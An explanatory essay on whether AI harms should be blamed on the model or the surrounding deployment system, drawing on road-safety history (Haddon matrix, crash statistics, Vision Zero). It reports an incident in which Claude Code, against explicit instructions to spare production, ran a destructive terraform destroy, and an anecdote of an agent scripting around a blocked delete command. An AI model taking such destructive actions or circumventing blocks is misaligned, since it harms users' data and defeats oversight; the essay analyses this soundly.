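# Attributing AI harms to the model or to the surrounding deployment system

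## What does it mean to blame the model, or the system around it?

When an AI system causes harm, people can look for the cause in the model, which is the trained network that turns inputs into outputs, or in the system around it while it is in use. That system includes the software that connects the model to tools, the model's permissions, the person giving it instructions and the organisation behind them all. The choice matters because people tend to fix whatever they blame. There was a similar argument about road safety in the twentieth century, when governments that had long blamed drivers for crashes began to change cars and roads as well.

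### One deletion, told two ways

On the night of 26 February 2026, Alexey Grigorev lost the production infrastructure (the live servers and data) of DataTalks.Club, an online community whose free courses have drawn more than 100,000 sign-ups. Claude Code, a programming tool made by the AI company Anthropic, had run the command that deleted it. Grigorev published his own account as alexeyondata, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, and went over the night again in an interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*

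The incident involved Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud servers, databases and networks. Terraform keeps a list of what it manages in a "state file", and its `destroy` command deletes everything on that list. Grigorev wanted to move a second website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. To save perhaps $5–10 a month, he added it to the Terraform project that already ran the course platform, although Claude advised keeping the two apart. He had also just changed laptops, and the state file was still on the old one. Because its list was empty, Terraform started to build everything again, which meant a hundred new resources instead of the five or six Grigorev expected.

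Grigorev stopped it partway and asked Claude to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder across. Claude unpacked it, and the old state file, which listed the live platform, replaced the new one. Grigorev did not notice. When Claude had trouble deleting the duplicates one at a time, it proposed `terraform destroy` as "cleaner and simpler". That seemed logical to Grigorev, and he let it run. The command deleted the database, which held two and a half years of student work, along with its automated backups.

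This incident can be blamed on the model. According to the interview, Grigorev had explicitly told Claude to leave production alone and to show him the list before deleting anything. Claude then replaced the file that determined what `destroy` would delete, switched from a narrow deletion method to a broad one, and ran it without noticing what was now on the list. Grigorev thinks he would not have made that mistake by hand. In a post on X, reproduced in deepakness's *Claude Code wiped entire production database*, he wrote, "Claude Code wiped our production database with a Terraform command."

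The set-up can equally be blamed. One state file covered the new site, the live platform and its test version, so one command could take down all of them. Claude Code was running in a mode that skips permission prompts, though a prompt might not have helped much, since Grigorev saw the proposal and agreed with it. Nothing protected the database against deletion, and Grigorev did not know that AWS removes a database's automated backups along with the database. Deletion protection, or one backup stored elsewhere, would have made the incident a minor problem. He got his data back only because AWS still held a copy that he could not see, which it restored 24 hours later.

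Journalists were divided in the same way. Fortune (2026) said the root cause was "a small setup mistake on a new laptop". Tom's Hardware ran the headline *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots*, but its article attributed the errors to "improper supervision".

Everyone here has the facts right. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, point out that a deletion like this one could come from a careless model, too much authority or a misunderstood task, and that each cause needs a different fix. They catalogued this deletion under "wrong target" because their rule picks the cause closest to the AI agent's decision. A rule that gave priority to permissions could have put it in their "unchecked authority" category.

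### Terms

| Term | Meaning | In the DataTalks.Club deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained network itself, apart from the software, tools and people around it | Claude |
| Deployment system | What surrounds a model in use: system prompt (standing instructions that accompany every use), scaffold, tools, permissions, interface, monitoring and the organisation that runs them | Claude Code's software, Terraform, access to the AWS account, the skipped prompts |
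| Scaffold | The code that passes inputs to a model, reads its outputs and connects it to tools | The program code of Claude Code |
| AI agent | A program in which a model chooses actions and carries them out through tools | Claude Code with Claude running inside it |
| Developer | Whoever trains the model | Anthropic |
| Deployer | Whoever puts the model to use in a product or organisation | Anthropic, which offers Claude Code as a product, and Grigorev, who let it loose on his servers |
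| User | The person who gives the AI agent its task | Grigorev |
| Hazard | A condition that can lead to harm but has not yet done so | A live database that one command could delete, backups included |
| AI incident | An event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm | The deletion |

The last definition shortens one from the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an AI incident as "an event, circumstance or series of events" in which "the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems" leads, "directly or indirectly", to harm. The harm may be to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. Because the definition includes the words "use" and "indirectly", an event can qualify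 even if the model did exactly as its user asked, so calling something an AI incident does not establish fault.

The term "AI system" has more than one meaning. The OECD defines it as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the whole arrangement of software, staff, review processes, incentives and workplace culture. "The AI system failed" can therefore mean that a network produced a bad output or that a company was badly run, which is a good reason to discuss the model and the deployment system separately.

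Even then, the division between the model and the system around it is not perfectly clear. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) groups training data, training methods, system prompts and scaffolds together as causes because all four stay the same from one use to the next. A model developer that also writes the system prompt and the scaffold, as Anthropic does for Claude Code, controls both the model and parts of the system around it.

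### Three questions inside "what caused it?"

People who ask what caused an incident may want to know what contributed to the harm, where someone could best have prevented it, or who should be held responsible for it. These questions have different answers for the DataTalks.Club deletion.

A factor contributed if the harm would have been absent or smaller without it. By that test, several factors contributed to the deletion: the forgotten state file, the shared Terraform project, Claude's unpacking of the archive, the `destroy` command, Grigorev's consent to it, and backups that disappeared with the database. Their contributions are not shares of a fixed total, so the need for the shared project does not make Claude's choice of command any less necessary to the disaster. Calling one factor the "root cause" mostly reflects where the investigator stopped. *Engineering a Safer World* (2012),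 a standard text by the MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson, lists common reasons for stopping at an event, such as that it is familiar, that it is the first one somebody knows how to correct, or that it is politically acceptable. Leveson also cites a suggestion by the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen that investigators so often stop at the operator because it is hard to trace causes back "through" a human being. It is not obviously easier to trace them back through a neural network.

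There is some evidence that the model contributed to the damage. Wang and colleagues recreated the situation, a `terraform destroy` with an old state file, and ran two commercial coding agents in it, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Neither agent caused the damage in any of its three sessions. Six sessions are very few, and a reconstruction cannot recover the whole conversation that led up to the command. Still, the result suggests that the set-up did not make the outcome inevitable, and that a different choice by the model would have saved the database.

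The best place to prevent a harm depends partly on who is trying to prevent it. Grigorev changed only the system around the model. He moved the state file to shared storage, turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS, set up backups that Terraform does not manage, and built a nightly job that restores a backup and checks that it works. He also stopped letting AI agents run Terraform commands. Most of these measures would protect the database just as well against a tired human typing the same command. They were cheap and he could make them himself, but he could not retrain Claude. Anthropic cannot repair its customers' backups one by one, but it can try to train a model that inspects a list before deleting what is on it, and every customer would get that model.

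Grigorev wrote "This incident was my fault", and he told Rootly that he does not think Claude is to blame. That seems fair up to a point, since he overrode the model's advice, turned off the prompts and agreed to the command. Others might fault Anthropic for offering a mode without prompts, or AWS over its backups, and courts have their own tests for dividing liability. If the responsibility is all Grigorev's, the natural remedy would be for him to be more careful, but he doesn't put much faith in that himself. Asked about the trade-offs he still accepts, he named overconfidence in his own Terraform skills as the remaining problem and said, "I think I still have that one."

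### Where does safety belong?

Arguments over single incidents reflect a more general disagreement. Writers in system safety, the branch of engineering that studies accidents in things like aircraft and chemical plants, hold that "safety is a system property, not a component property", as Leveson puts it in *Engineering a Safer World*. Their main reason is that accidents can happen without any component failing. When the Mars Polar Lander unfolded its legs during descent in 1999, the movement produced spurious signals, as engineers knew it would. The software, following its specification, interpreted the signals as a landing and shut down the engines, and the craft crashed. The legs and software both met their requirements, so making either more reliable would not have prevented the crash. Terraform and AWS likewise worked as designed on the night of Grigorev's deletion.

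*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies this to AI, arguing that technical choices about the model alone cannot make an AI system safe, because the harm depends on the people and institutions that use it. Dobbe's example is predictive policing. Even after a department corrects a crime-prediction model for bias by every available metric, the discrimination continues if officers keep making more arrests in neighbourhoods they already over-police, and the new arrest records feed into the next model. Kroll and colleagues add that good scores on tests of fairness, robustness or alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend) are necessary but do not establish safety. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the point about deliberate misuse in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), comparing building a model that nobody can misuse to building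 a computer that nobody can use for bad things.

System-safety writers also think that blame gets in the way of repair. One case they cite is from 1972, when a cargo door came open on an American Airlines DC-10 over Windsor, Ontario, and the pilot only just landed the plane. Investigators recommended design changes. The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, blamed the baggage handler who had closed the door, and settled for a fix to stop handlers forcing it. Two years later the same thing happened to a full Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris, and 346 people died. The manufacturer had let its judgment of who was at fault decide what to change. In *Safety-III*, Leveson (2026) says that there is no such thing as a root cause, and that investigators should ask why the existing controls failed to prevent the loss.

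The case for looking at the model starts with the fact that one trained network runs in many places at once. If training has left it with a bad disposition, meaning a stable tendency to act in a certain way, every product built on it inherits that disposition, and a string of apparently separate incidents may have one cause. Ezell and colleagues, who otherwise borrow heavily from system safety, say that constant causes like this can be "responsible for entire classes of incidents". They cite OpenAI's update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025, which left the model overly flattering and agreeable. OpenAI's hypothesis was that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial separately, had combined to cause the problem. No single user's set-up explains a change like that. Developers clearly believe that training can help make models safe. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) calls each Claude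 model Anthropic's best attempt at one that is "both safe and beneficial".

The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. Leveson wants to control how components behave as well as how they interact. Cullen O'Keefe, replying to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), accepts that some measures belong at the level of the system or the deployment, and objects only to blanket statements that rule out one level or the other. The remaining disagreement is largely empirical, about how much harm improving only the model would prevent, and how much improving only its surroundings would.

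Where to place the blame depends partly on whether the surrounding system can contain a capable model. Grigorev told Rootly about a story he had seen online, in which someone blocked a coding agent from using a dangerous delete command and the agent wrote a short script that did the same thing. He concludes that an AI agent should have no route to production at all, which is a system-safety answer. But the model in the story also has a disposition to work around obstacles, which would weaken many safeguards in other systems too. The fuller case for changing the model rests on examples like this.

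### Why compare this with road safety?

*Unsafe at Any AUC*, by Kroll and colleagues, takes its title from Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), replacing speed with AUC, a common score of model performance. Nader attacked the view, sponsored by the car industry, that crashes were isolated events caused mostly by reckless drivers. A driver, like an AI model, is usually the last to act before the harm and so tends to be blamed first. Drivers often had made mistakes, and reformers could accept this while looking for other places to intervene. The physician William Haddon, for example, divided a crash into what happens before, during and after it. Road safety researchers can also use decades of death counts to check whether changing the surroundings worked, while no comparable record exists yet for AI.

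Defenders of model-level action would point to an obvious weakness in the comparison, which is that a bad driver drives only one car. A model with a bad habit is more like a faulty brake that a manufacturer has fitted to a million cars, and nobody doubts that the brake itself needs fixing.

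## How did the Haddon matrix replace the search for the driver at fault?

In December 1922 a Brooklyn newspaper printed a rhyme about the troublesome parts of an automobile, the worst of which was the "nut behind the wheel". Popik collects later versions from Ohio, Wisconsin and California in *The most dangerous part of an automobile is the nut behind the wheel*. The joke fitted a common belief that crashes happened because somebody drove badly, and that safer roads therefore required better drivers.

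### Better drivers

When President Harry Truman opened a national highway safety conference in May 1946, he put aside his prepared speech to attack reckless drivers. He complained that anyone in his home state of Missouri could buy a driving licence for 25 cents at the corner drugstore. As Weingroff recounts in *President Dwight D Eisenhower and the Federal Role in Highway Safety*, Truman put his hopes in "enforcement, engineering, and education". The conference drew up a programme of stricter policing, uniform traffic laws, sounder licensing, lessons in schools, publicity and better highways. As Weingroff describes it, the programme's engineering covered roads but not the design of cars. According to the Federal Highway Administration, the government had no authority to make carmakers build safer vehicles. On 15 December 1954 President Eisenhower fronted a campaign that asked the country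 to drive for one day without an accident.

Blaming the driver suited the car industry. Companies had done so for years, according to the 1960s Time essay *Why Cars Must-and Can-Be Made Safer*, citing a National Safety Council estimate that careless driving caused 85% of accidents. Early cars had windscreens of ordinary plate glass. The historian Amy Gangloff told 99% Invisible, for *The Nut Behind the Wheel*, that in the first half of the 20th century the idea that a car's design might affect your chance of surviving a crash "wasn't even on the radar".

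Truman had some reason for optimism. Deaths per 100 million vehicle miles fell from 12 in 1941 to 9.8 in 1946, and he credited the safety campaign. But Americans drove more and more, and by 1966 the yearly toll was climbing towards 50,000. Weingroff concludes that the old belief that "drivers could be convinced or taught to drive safely" had proved insufficient. The rising total shows that lessons and policing were not enough, but not that they were useless, since more driving would have raised it anyway.

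### Falls and energy

Hugh De Haven had survived a serious plane crash as a pilot in the First World War and wanted to know why others had died in much milder ones. Haddon, in *The Pre-Crash, Crash, and Post-Crash Parts of the Highway Safety Problem*, says the question haunted De Haven until the Second World War, when he set out to answer it. In 1942, De Haven published a study of people who had survived falls of 50 to 150 feet.

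Falls are a good stand-in for crashes. Ignoring air resistance, a person who falls 50 feet lands at about 39 miles an hour, and one who falls 150 feet lands at about 67. Whether the person survives depends heavily on how far the body travels while stopping. The average deceleration is *v*²/2*d*, where *v* is the impact speed and *d* is the stopping distance, so at the same speed, stopping over six inches instead of one cuts the average deceleration to a sixth. De Haven later remarked that hitting a surface at 50 miles an hour put less force on the head than slipping and hitting ice, if the surface gave way by five or six inches.

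Other researchers confirmed that the body can withstand great force if something spreads the load. *Reducing Injuries and Their Results* (Baker and Haddon, 1974) cites John Stapp, who strapped himself in and, without permanent injury, went from 632 miles an hour to a standstill in 1.4 seconds, or about 20 times the acceleration of gravity. De Haven's work implied that most people who died in car crashes would have lived if manufacturers had designed cars to protect them better. It also separated the cause of a crash from the cause of a death, which people had treated as one question. A driver's mistake might cause a crash in which a rigid dashboard kills the occupant.

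De Haven's work left open what all these injuries had in common. In 1949 the epidemiologist John Gordon had observed that injuries vary by season, place and social group, much as infectious diseases do. But he took the equivalent of the germ to be things like a loose floorboard. In epidemiology, the agent of an injury is the thing without which that injury cannot occur. Haddon points out in *Advances in the Epidemiology of Injuries as a Basis for Public Policy* that a loose floorboard cannot be the agent, because people get hurt without one.

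The psychologist James Gibson wrote in 1961 that "injuries to a living organism can be produced only by some energy interchange." The energy may be mechanical, thermal, radiant, chemical or electrical. Haddon attended part of the conference where Gibson presented his paper but did not hear it, and he reached essentially the same idea three months later. He added that some injuries, such as drowning and carbon monoxide poisoning, come from interference with the body's own exchange of energy.

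On this account, the car only carries mechanical energy to the body, much as a mosquito carries the malaria parasite. Confusing the carrier with the energy would muddle any attempt at control. If energy does the damage, people can try to block, slow or divert it anywhere between its source and the body, regardless of who released it.

### The law catches up

Scientists had known much of this for years before it affected many cars. Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* brought the argument to the public in 1965. Kroll and colleagues describe Nader as spreading responsibility for safety across society, including carmakers. In the *Unsafe at Any Speed 55th Anniversary Auto Safety Report* (2021), Nader recalled "laissez-faire run amok" and no laws at all about the vehicles themselves.

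On 9 September 1966 President Lyndon Johnson signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act and the Highway Safety Act, which led to federal standards for vehicles and for the states' safety programmes. Nader's book was one reason for these laws, but Weingroff thinks the federal role had been growing slowly since Eisenhower's time, and the death toll was hard to ignore. Haddon became the first head of the agency that is now the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). From the start of 1968 every new car had to have three features that reduce injuries in a crash but do not prevent one: a steering assembly that absorbed energy, a laminated windscreen, and belts that held the upper body as well as the hips.

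### How the matrix works

Haddon first divided a crash into three phases. The pre-crash phase includes everything that makes a crash more likely, such as drunk driving, a burst tyre or a badly signed road. The crash phase includes everything that affects whether people are hurt, and how badly, once a crash has started, such as a door that flies open and lets people fall onto the road. The post-crash phase includes everything that affects whether the injured survive, such as the quality of the ambulance service.

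People who wanted to keep the attention on the first phase argued that nobody needed to design for crashes because cars and drivers should not crash. Haddon responded by estimating that at least one American car in five would at some point have someone injured inside it, and that about one in thirty would injure or kill a pedestrian. A carmaker can be sure that there will be millions of these cars, even though it cannot know which ones. Yet Haddon wrote that designers had spent seventy years building steering shafts "like a spear aimed at the driver's chest". He found the third phase just as neglected. In a survey of 133 cities and towns, 76% of the replies mentioned no specific training for getting injured people out of wrecked vehicles.

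The second dimension of the matrix is the factors involved in each phase. In the simplest version, these are the human, the vehicle that carries the energy (called the "vector" if it is a living thing, such as a biting dog), and the environment. Three phases and three factors give nine cells, and the user tries to think of measures for each one. Haddon's worked example is a factory machine that can catch a worker's hand.

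| Phase | Human | Vehicle (the machine) | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-event | Make workers better at avoiding injury | Shield the moving parts | Provide better supervision |
| Event | Do not hire workers who are easily injured | Fit an automatic shutoff and alarm for when the machine catches someone | Fit alarms that other people can set off |
| Post-event | Teach workers what to do when injured | Fit an emergency release to free a hand after the machine has stopped | Provide emergency care, later treatment and rehabilitation |
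| Results | Injured people, and the cost | Damaged equipment, and the cost | Damage to surroundings and society, and the cost |

Haddon put the total damage at the end of the bottom row because the purpose of all nine cells is to reduce it. A manager who blames a careless worker will probably think of training, the first cell, and may never consider the emergency release.

Analysts often split the environment into physical and sociocultural columns, which gives the matrix twelve cells. In Iowa DOT's *Sample Haddon Matrix Applied to Motor Vehicle Crashes*, the physical column lists road lighting before the crash, guard rails during it and the distance to a trauma centre afterwards. The social column lists drink-driving laws, seat-belt laws and funding for emergency medicine. Supervision in Haddon's factory would go in the social column.

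Carol Runyan, an injury researcher at the University of North Carolina, explained in 1998 that a measure belongs in the row for the phase in which it takes effect. Builders install a smoke detector long before any fire, but it works during the fire, so it is an event-phase measure. An airbag belongs to the crash phase for the same reason. Users of the matrix also have to decide what "the event" is. In a house fire, it could be the moment when a cigarette lands in a wastebasket, when the sofa catches light or when smoke overcomes a child. Runyan considers the choice arbitrary, but "before" and "after" have no fixed meaning until users make it.

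### Active and passive measures

In the early 1960s Haddon began calling a safety measure active if it requires a lot of action from the people it protects, and passive if it requires none. Telling everyone to boil their water is active, while purifying the public supply is passive. Many measures fall in between. Haddon wanted proven passive measures to have priority because public health agencies had long found that measures work much less well when they depend on the public's continued cooperation.

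Haddon and Susan Baker drew on seat-belt research to compare persuasion with design. In a town with two cable television networks, researchers showed professionally made seat-belt messages on only one. Its viewers did not wear belts any more often than the other network's viewers. Carmakers then added a warning light and buzzer to 1972 models, but these had no substantial effect because most people found ways around them. In 1974 carmakers made cars that would not start until the people in front had dealt with their belts. Early results showed about half of drivers wearing belts in these cars, compared with a quarter in cars without the lock. Design had changed behaviour more than persuasion had, but nearly half of the drivers still went without belts. Airbags avoid this problem because they work without any action by the driver.

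Passive measures still require someone to act, usually a manufacturer or a public authority. Haddon thought that sorting measures this way "forces an examination of who should do what". By 1980, American carmakers had spent more than twelve years fighting proposals to require automatic crash protection, arguing that safety was up to the individual. Haddon compared their attitude to dealing with polio by keeping children out of swimming pools when a vaccine was available.

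Haddon had a second scheme, a list of ten strategies that runs roughly from the creation of a hazard to the repair of the damage. He found it more satisfactory than the matrix in many respects. He had worked on it since 1962, and a 1970 article, "On the Escape of Tigers", made it well known. The first version dealt with energy, but by 1980 he had extended it to hazards of every kind. The examples below are his.

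| Strategy | Example |
|---|---|
| 1. Prevent the creation of the hazard | Do not produce plutonium |
| 2. Reduce the amount of it | Lower the speed of vehicles |
| 3. Prevent its release | Bolt the roofs of mines |
| 4. Change how fast or where it is released | Brakes |
| 5. Separate it in time or space from what needs protection | Walkways over hazards |
| 6. Put a material barrier in between | Surgeons' gloves |
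| 7. Change its basic qualities | Roadside poles that break away when hit |
| 8. Make what needs protection more resistant | Immunisation |
| 9. Begin to counter the damage already done | Free trapped miners |
| 10. Stabilise, repair and rehabilitate | Physical rehabilitation |

### Two cautions and a third dimension

Haddon cautioned that the list and the matrix help people think about possible measures but do not supply a formula for action, because every case has its own features. He also cautioned that they cannot settle whether a society should try to reduce a given kind of injury and can only help it find ways to do so once it has decided.

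The second caution was that both schemes focus on ways to reduce damage, which he called "a substantially different matter indeed" from causation. Pasteurising milk protects people even if nobody knows which germs were in it. Evacuating the neighbourhood of a burning chemical plant works before anyone has identified the fumes. Baker and Haddon concluded that the importance of a cause should not determine which measure to choose. Psychological problems may start many crashes, but screening drivers for them may not be worth the money. A good guard rail protects drunk drivers, inexperienced drivers, and people whose brakes have failed.

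Causes still matter, and Haddon agreed that knowing them often helps. De Haven's whole contribution was causal research on how a sudden stop injures a body. But Haddon could often do without knowing what caused the crash. The matrix helps people find the best place to prevent a harm, but it does not determine who should be held responsible for it. Haddon had strong opinions on that, and thought that emphasis on the individual usually ended in blaming the victim, but those opinions don't follow from the matrix.

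The matrix also doesn't show which cells matter most, because it gives them all the same space. Haddon suggested drawing arrows between cells that affect each other, such as the body and the machine during an accident, but an arrow does not show how strong the effect is, or whether one measure makes another unnecessary. The lists of factors can also get very long. Derakhshani, Sadeghi-Bazarghani and colleagues (2019), in *Extending classic Haddon’s matrix for road safety promotion*, extracted 467 factors from 57 articles on road injuries and reduced them to 76, of which 41 belonged to the pre-event phase. That count reflects what researchers have studied, and a safety official with a limited budget would still not know which factors to address first.

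Some entries in Haddon's table are also objectionable. Refusing to hire people who are easily injured would exclude someone with haemophilia, but it has the same status in the table as a shield over the moving parts.

Runyan's answer in 1998 was to add a third dimension, made up of the values by which people choose among the measures. She suggested effectiveness, cost, freedom, equity, stigma, the preferences of those affected, and feasibility. The planners decide how much each value matters, then rate each measure on it. If they want a number, they multiply each rating by the weight of its value and add up the results:

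score = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*r*ₙ

Here each *w* is the weight of a value and each *r* is the measure's rating on it.

Runyan's example is a town where cigarettes start many fatal fires. The town could pay firefighters to install free smoke detectors in the homes of people who prove with tax records that they are poor, or it could press for a law requiring self-extinguishing cigarettes. The detectors cost taxpayers money, and having to show tax records may embarrass people. The law puts the burden on manufacturers, but a town probably cannot pass it alone. Runyan advises considering feasibility last, because people who start with it reject good ideas too early.

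The arithmetic can look more objective than it is, because the weights are judgments and a planner who changes them can change which option scores highest. Its advantage over an unaided choice is that other people can see the weights and argue with them.

### Does human error cause 94% of crashes?

The focus on driver error persisted. In January 2022, NHTSA, Haddon's former agency, still stated on its website that "94% of serious crashes are due to human error". Similar figures have circulated for decades. Stanford CIS (2013) lists figures of 95% from a 1980 British study and 99% from a 2001 American study.

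The best-known early figure on crash causes comes from *Tri-Level Study of the Causes of Traffic Accidents* (Treat, Tumbas and colleagues, 1977), for which technicians went to 2,258 crashes in one Indiana county soon after they happened. A team that included a human-factors specialist, an automotive engineer and a crash reconstruction specialist then examined 420 of them in depth. The team counted something as a cause if the crash would not have happened without it, and one crash could have several causes. The team found a definite or probable human cause in 92.6% of the crashes, an environmental cause in 33.8% and a vehicle cause in 12.6%.

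These percentages mean that better behaviour by someone would probably have prevented about nine crashes out of ten, and a better environment would probably have prevented a third. They add up to 139% because some crashes had more than one cause. If we count only the causes the team felt certain of, the share of crashes with a human cause drops to about 71%.

Treat and colleagues also held drivers to a higher standard than cars. They compared each driver with an alert, sober person who practised good defensive driving, but compared each car with cars as manufacturers then built them. An average driver could therefore count as a cause, while a car counted only if it was worse than when new. The researchers acknowledged that they would have recorded many more vehicle causes if their normal car had had automatic radar brakes. They also warned that people who know a crash happened tend to overestimate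 how avoidable it was, and said that the best remedy for a human cause might be a change to the car or the road.

David Shinar, one of the researchers, later complained that the study "gets cited a lot for the wrong reason". Green's *Accident Statistics on Driver Error* quotes him as saying that the study never claimed to show that drivers caused the accidents, only that different behaviour would have prevented them. His account is a little generous, because the study calls these factors causes on almost every page, though it clearly defines what it means by a cause.

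The 94% figure comes from a survey of 5,470 crashes between 2005 and 2007, summarised in NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation* (2015). For each crash, researchers identified the event that made it happen, such as a car drifting out of its lane, and then coded the immediate reason for that event. NHTSA calls this the "critical reason" and describes it as often the last failure in the chain. The researchers normally coded only one per crash. They assigned it to the driver in 94% of crashes, to the vehicle in 2% and to the environment in 2%, and could not determine it in the remaining 2%.

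These figures add up to 100% only because the coders had to pick one reason per crash, so they are not shares of the blame. The Indiana team had found an environmental cause in a third of crashes, compared with 2% here. The two studies looked at different places in different decades, but the coding rule alone would produce a drop like this. When a driver takes a badly marked bend too fast, the coders record the speed, because it is the last failure, and leave out the markings.

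Suppose 100 drivers each look away just as the car in front brakes, and all of them crash. Better attention would have prevented every crash, and so would automatic brakes. Someone coding the causes would record 100 driver errors and no vehicle failures, because no part of any car broke. The coder is recording who acted last, which is usually the driver, who has the controls until impact. The rule that Wang and colleagues applied to the DataTalks.Club deletion has a similar bias.

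Even a complete explanation of why cars crash would cover only the first row of Haddon's matrix, because the critical reason for a crash does not explain why one driver survived and another died.

NHTSA warned in 2015 that the critical reason was "not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash". Officials left out this warning when they repeated the 94% figure. According to Transport Topics' *NTSB’s Homendy Calls DOT’s Serious Crash Stat Misleading*, state agencies and the federal transport department often used the figure to promote automated vehicles. They reasoned that if people cause 94% of crashes, a car without a human driver should prevent most of them. But without a driver, some other part of the system acts last, and that part can fail too.

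In January 2022, Jennifer Homendy, chair of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, publicly asked for the figure's removal. She told Streetsblog, for *'It Ain't 94 Percent'* (2022), that repeating it is "almost letting everybody else off the hook", meaning planners, engineers and regulators. She did not deny that drivers have responsibilities. NHTSA took the figure down within days. Green finds some irony in Homendy's objection, since a 2009 review of 27 NTSB investigations found that the board itself had identified a human cause in 26.

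One Maine resident sent NHTSA's summary of its crash survey to the state legislature in support of a bill, arguing that vehicle inspections do nothing for safety because mechanical failure causes only 2% of crashes. The survey could not support that conclusion, because its researchers had mostly looked at the outside of the vehicles, at things like tyres, and had not inspected them in detail. Haddon had already written, in his account of the three phases, that crash statistics miss most vehicle defects because hardly anyone looks for them.

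## What does Vision Zero ask of the people who design a system?

Haddon's matrix helps people find places to reduce a harm, but it leaves open how far to reduce it and who is responsible for doing so. In October 1997 the Swedish parliament answered both questions for road traffic when it adopted a policy called Vision Zero. Its long-term goal is that nobody is killed or seriously injured on the roads, and the people who design the road system have ultimate responsibility for meeting it.

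### Where the zero came from

In January 1995, Sweden's infrastructure minister, Ines Uusmann, visited the Swedish Road Administration and asked its new director of traffic safety, Claes Tingvall, how many road deaths Sweden should aim for in the long term. He answered "Zero". Tingvall recalls in *Vision Zero: How It All Started* (2023) that the room went quiet, because road administrations everywhere weighed deaths against travel time and cost. He compared the roads to a workplace, where an employer may not trade workers' lives for profit. Uusmann, who had a background in occupational safety, wanted to hear more. That evening the head of the administration told Tingvall that a safety director who talked about zero should not expect to stay in the job long.

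Sweden already had one of the lowest rates of road casualties in the world, according to *Vision zero: a toolkit for road safety in the modern era*, so the case for zero was a moral one. Vision Zero also changed what officials counted. One of parliament's earlier goals, from 1982, was to steadily reduce the total number of people killed and injured. Matts-Åke Belin, a Swedish road safety official, points out in the chapter after Tingvall's that this goal could in theory have been met while deaths rose, if injuries fell enough. Vision Zero covers only deaths, and injuries from which the victim does not recover within a certain time. Every party supported it in 1997, though Tingvall is not sure that all the members understood what they had decided.

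### Three rules

In most countries, traffic law tells road users to behave in a way that avoids accidents. If two cars collide, at least one driver has therefore broken the law by definition. Tingvall and Haworth (1999), in *Vision Zero*, set out the three rules with which Sweden replaced this principle:

1. System designers always have the ultimate responsibility for the design, running and use of the roads, and so for their level of safety.
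2. Road users are responsible for following the rules that the designers set.
3. If users break those rules because they don't know them, don't accept them or can't follow them, or if people get hurt anyway, the designers must take further steps against deaths and serious injuries.

Tingvall remembers that the demand for further steps was so controversial that it went in and out of the draft from day to day. The demand changes the response to speeding, for example. The philosopher Jessica Nihlén Fahlquist (2009), in *Saving lives in road traffic*, reports that about half of Swedish drivers broke the speed limits, and that universal obedience would have saved an estimated 150 lives a year. Under the old principle, the drivers are at fault and the matter can end there. Vision Zero still holds them at fault, but it also requires the road authority to find out why so many people speed and do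 something about it, perhaps by narrowing the road or installing cameras. Belin (2012), in *Public road safety policy change and its implementation*, describes a chain of responsibility that "both begins and ends with the system designers".

The term "system designer" includes road authorities, carmakers, driving schools, haulage companies, the police, hospitals and almost everyone else except individual road users. The same person can be both a user and a designer. When Alexey Grigorev lost his database, he was the user who approved the `destroy` command, but he was also the designer who had put the live platform and the new website in one Terraform project. By the logic of Vision Zero, his admission of fault would not settle the question of his responsibility as a designer, or that of Anthropic and AWS.

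Nihlén Fahlquist had already offered a way to understand these rules in *Responsibility ascriptions and Vision Zero* (2006). Backward-looking responsibility carries blame for something that has already happened. Forward-looking responsibility concerns a result that somebody is supposed to bring about, and it carries blame only if that person fails. Vision Zero leaves backward-looking responsibility and some forward-looking responsibility with individual road users, and gives designers an explicit forward-looking responsibility as well.

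A drunk driver who kills a cyclist therefore still goes to court, but carmakers and road authorities have to work on stopping the next drunk driver, who will probably be somebody else. Their work doesn't reduce drivers' own duty, since a safer junction doesn't excuse anyone from looking before they pull out. If a road authority knows that a junction is deadly and leaves it alone, people can reasonably blame it for the next death too.

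### What the body can tolerate

Tingvall and Haworth consider a road safe enough when no crash a designer can foresee would exceed what the human body can tolerate. They assume that people will keep crashing, so designers must either rule out a type of crash or keep its force below the level that causes lasting harm. Tingvall credits Haddon with the idea of controlling energy, which Tingvall's own team expressed as speeds.

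| What can collide | Possible top speed |
|---|---|
| A car and a pedestrian | 30 km/h |
| Two cars, side-on, at a junction | 50 km/h |
| Two cars, head-on | 70 km/h |
| Only a car and the road's own structures, such as a barrier | 100 km/h or more |

These long-term guidelines assume that cars follow the best current design practice and that everyone wears a seat belt. Tingvall adds that the driver must be sober and within the speed limit.

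Small differences in speed matter because kinetic energy rises with the square of speed:

*E* = ½*mv*²

Here *m* is the mass of the car and *v* is its speed. The mass cancels out when we compare the same car at two speeds, so a driver doing 50 km/h in a 30 km/h zone is going two-thirds faster than the limit but brings (50/30)², or about 2.8 times, as much energy to a collision. At 70 km/h the energy is about 5.4 times what it is at 30 km/h, and at 100 km/h it is about 11 times.

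People can survive the higher speeds in the table because the car absorbs much of the energy before it reaches them. A pedestrian has no such protection. A car's front also has much more room to crumple than its door, which helps explain why the limit is higher for head-on crashes than for side impacts. Hugh De Haven had found that people who survived falls also needed distance to stop.

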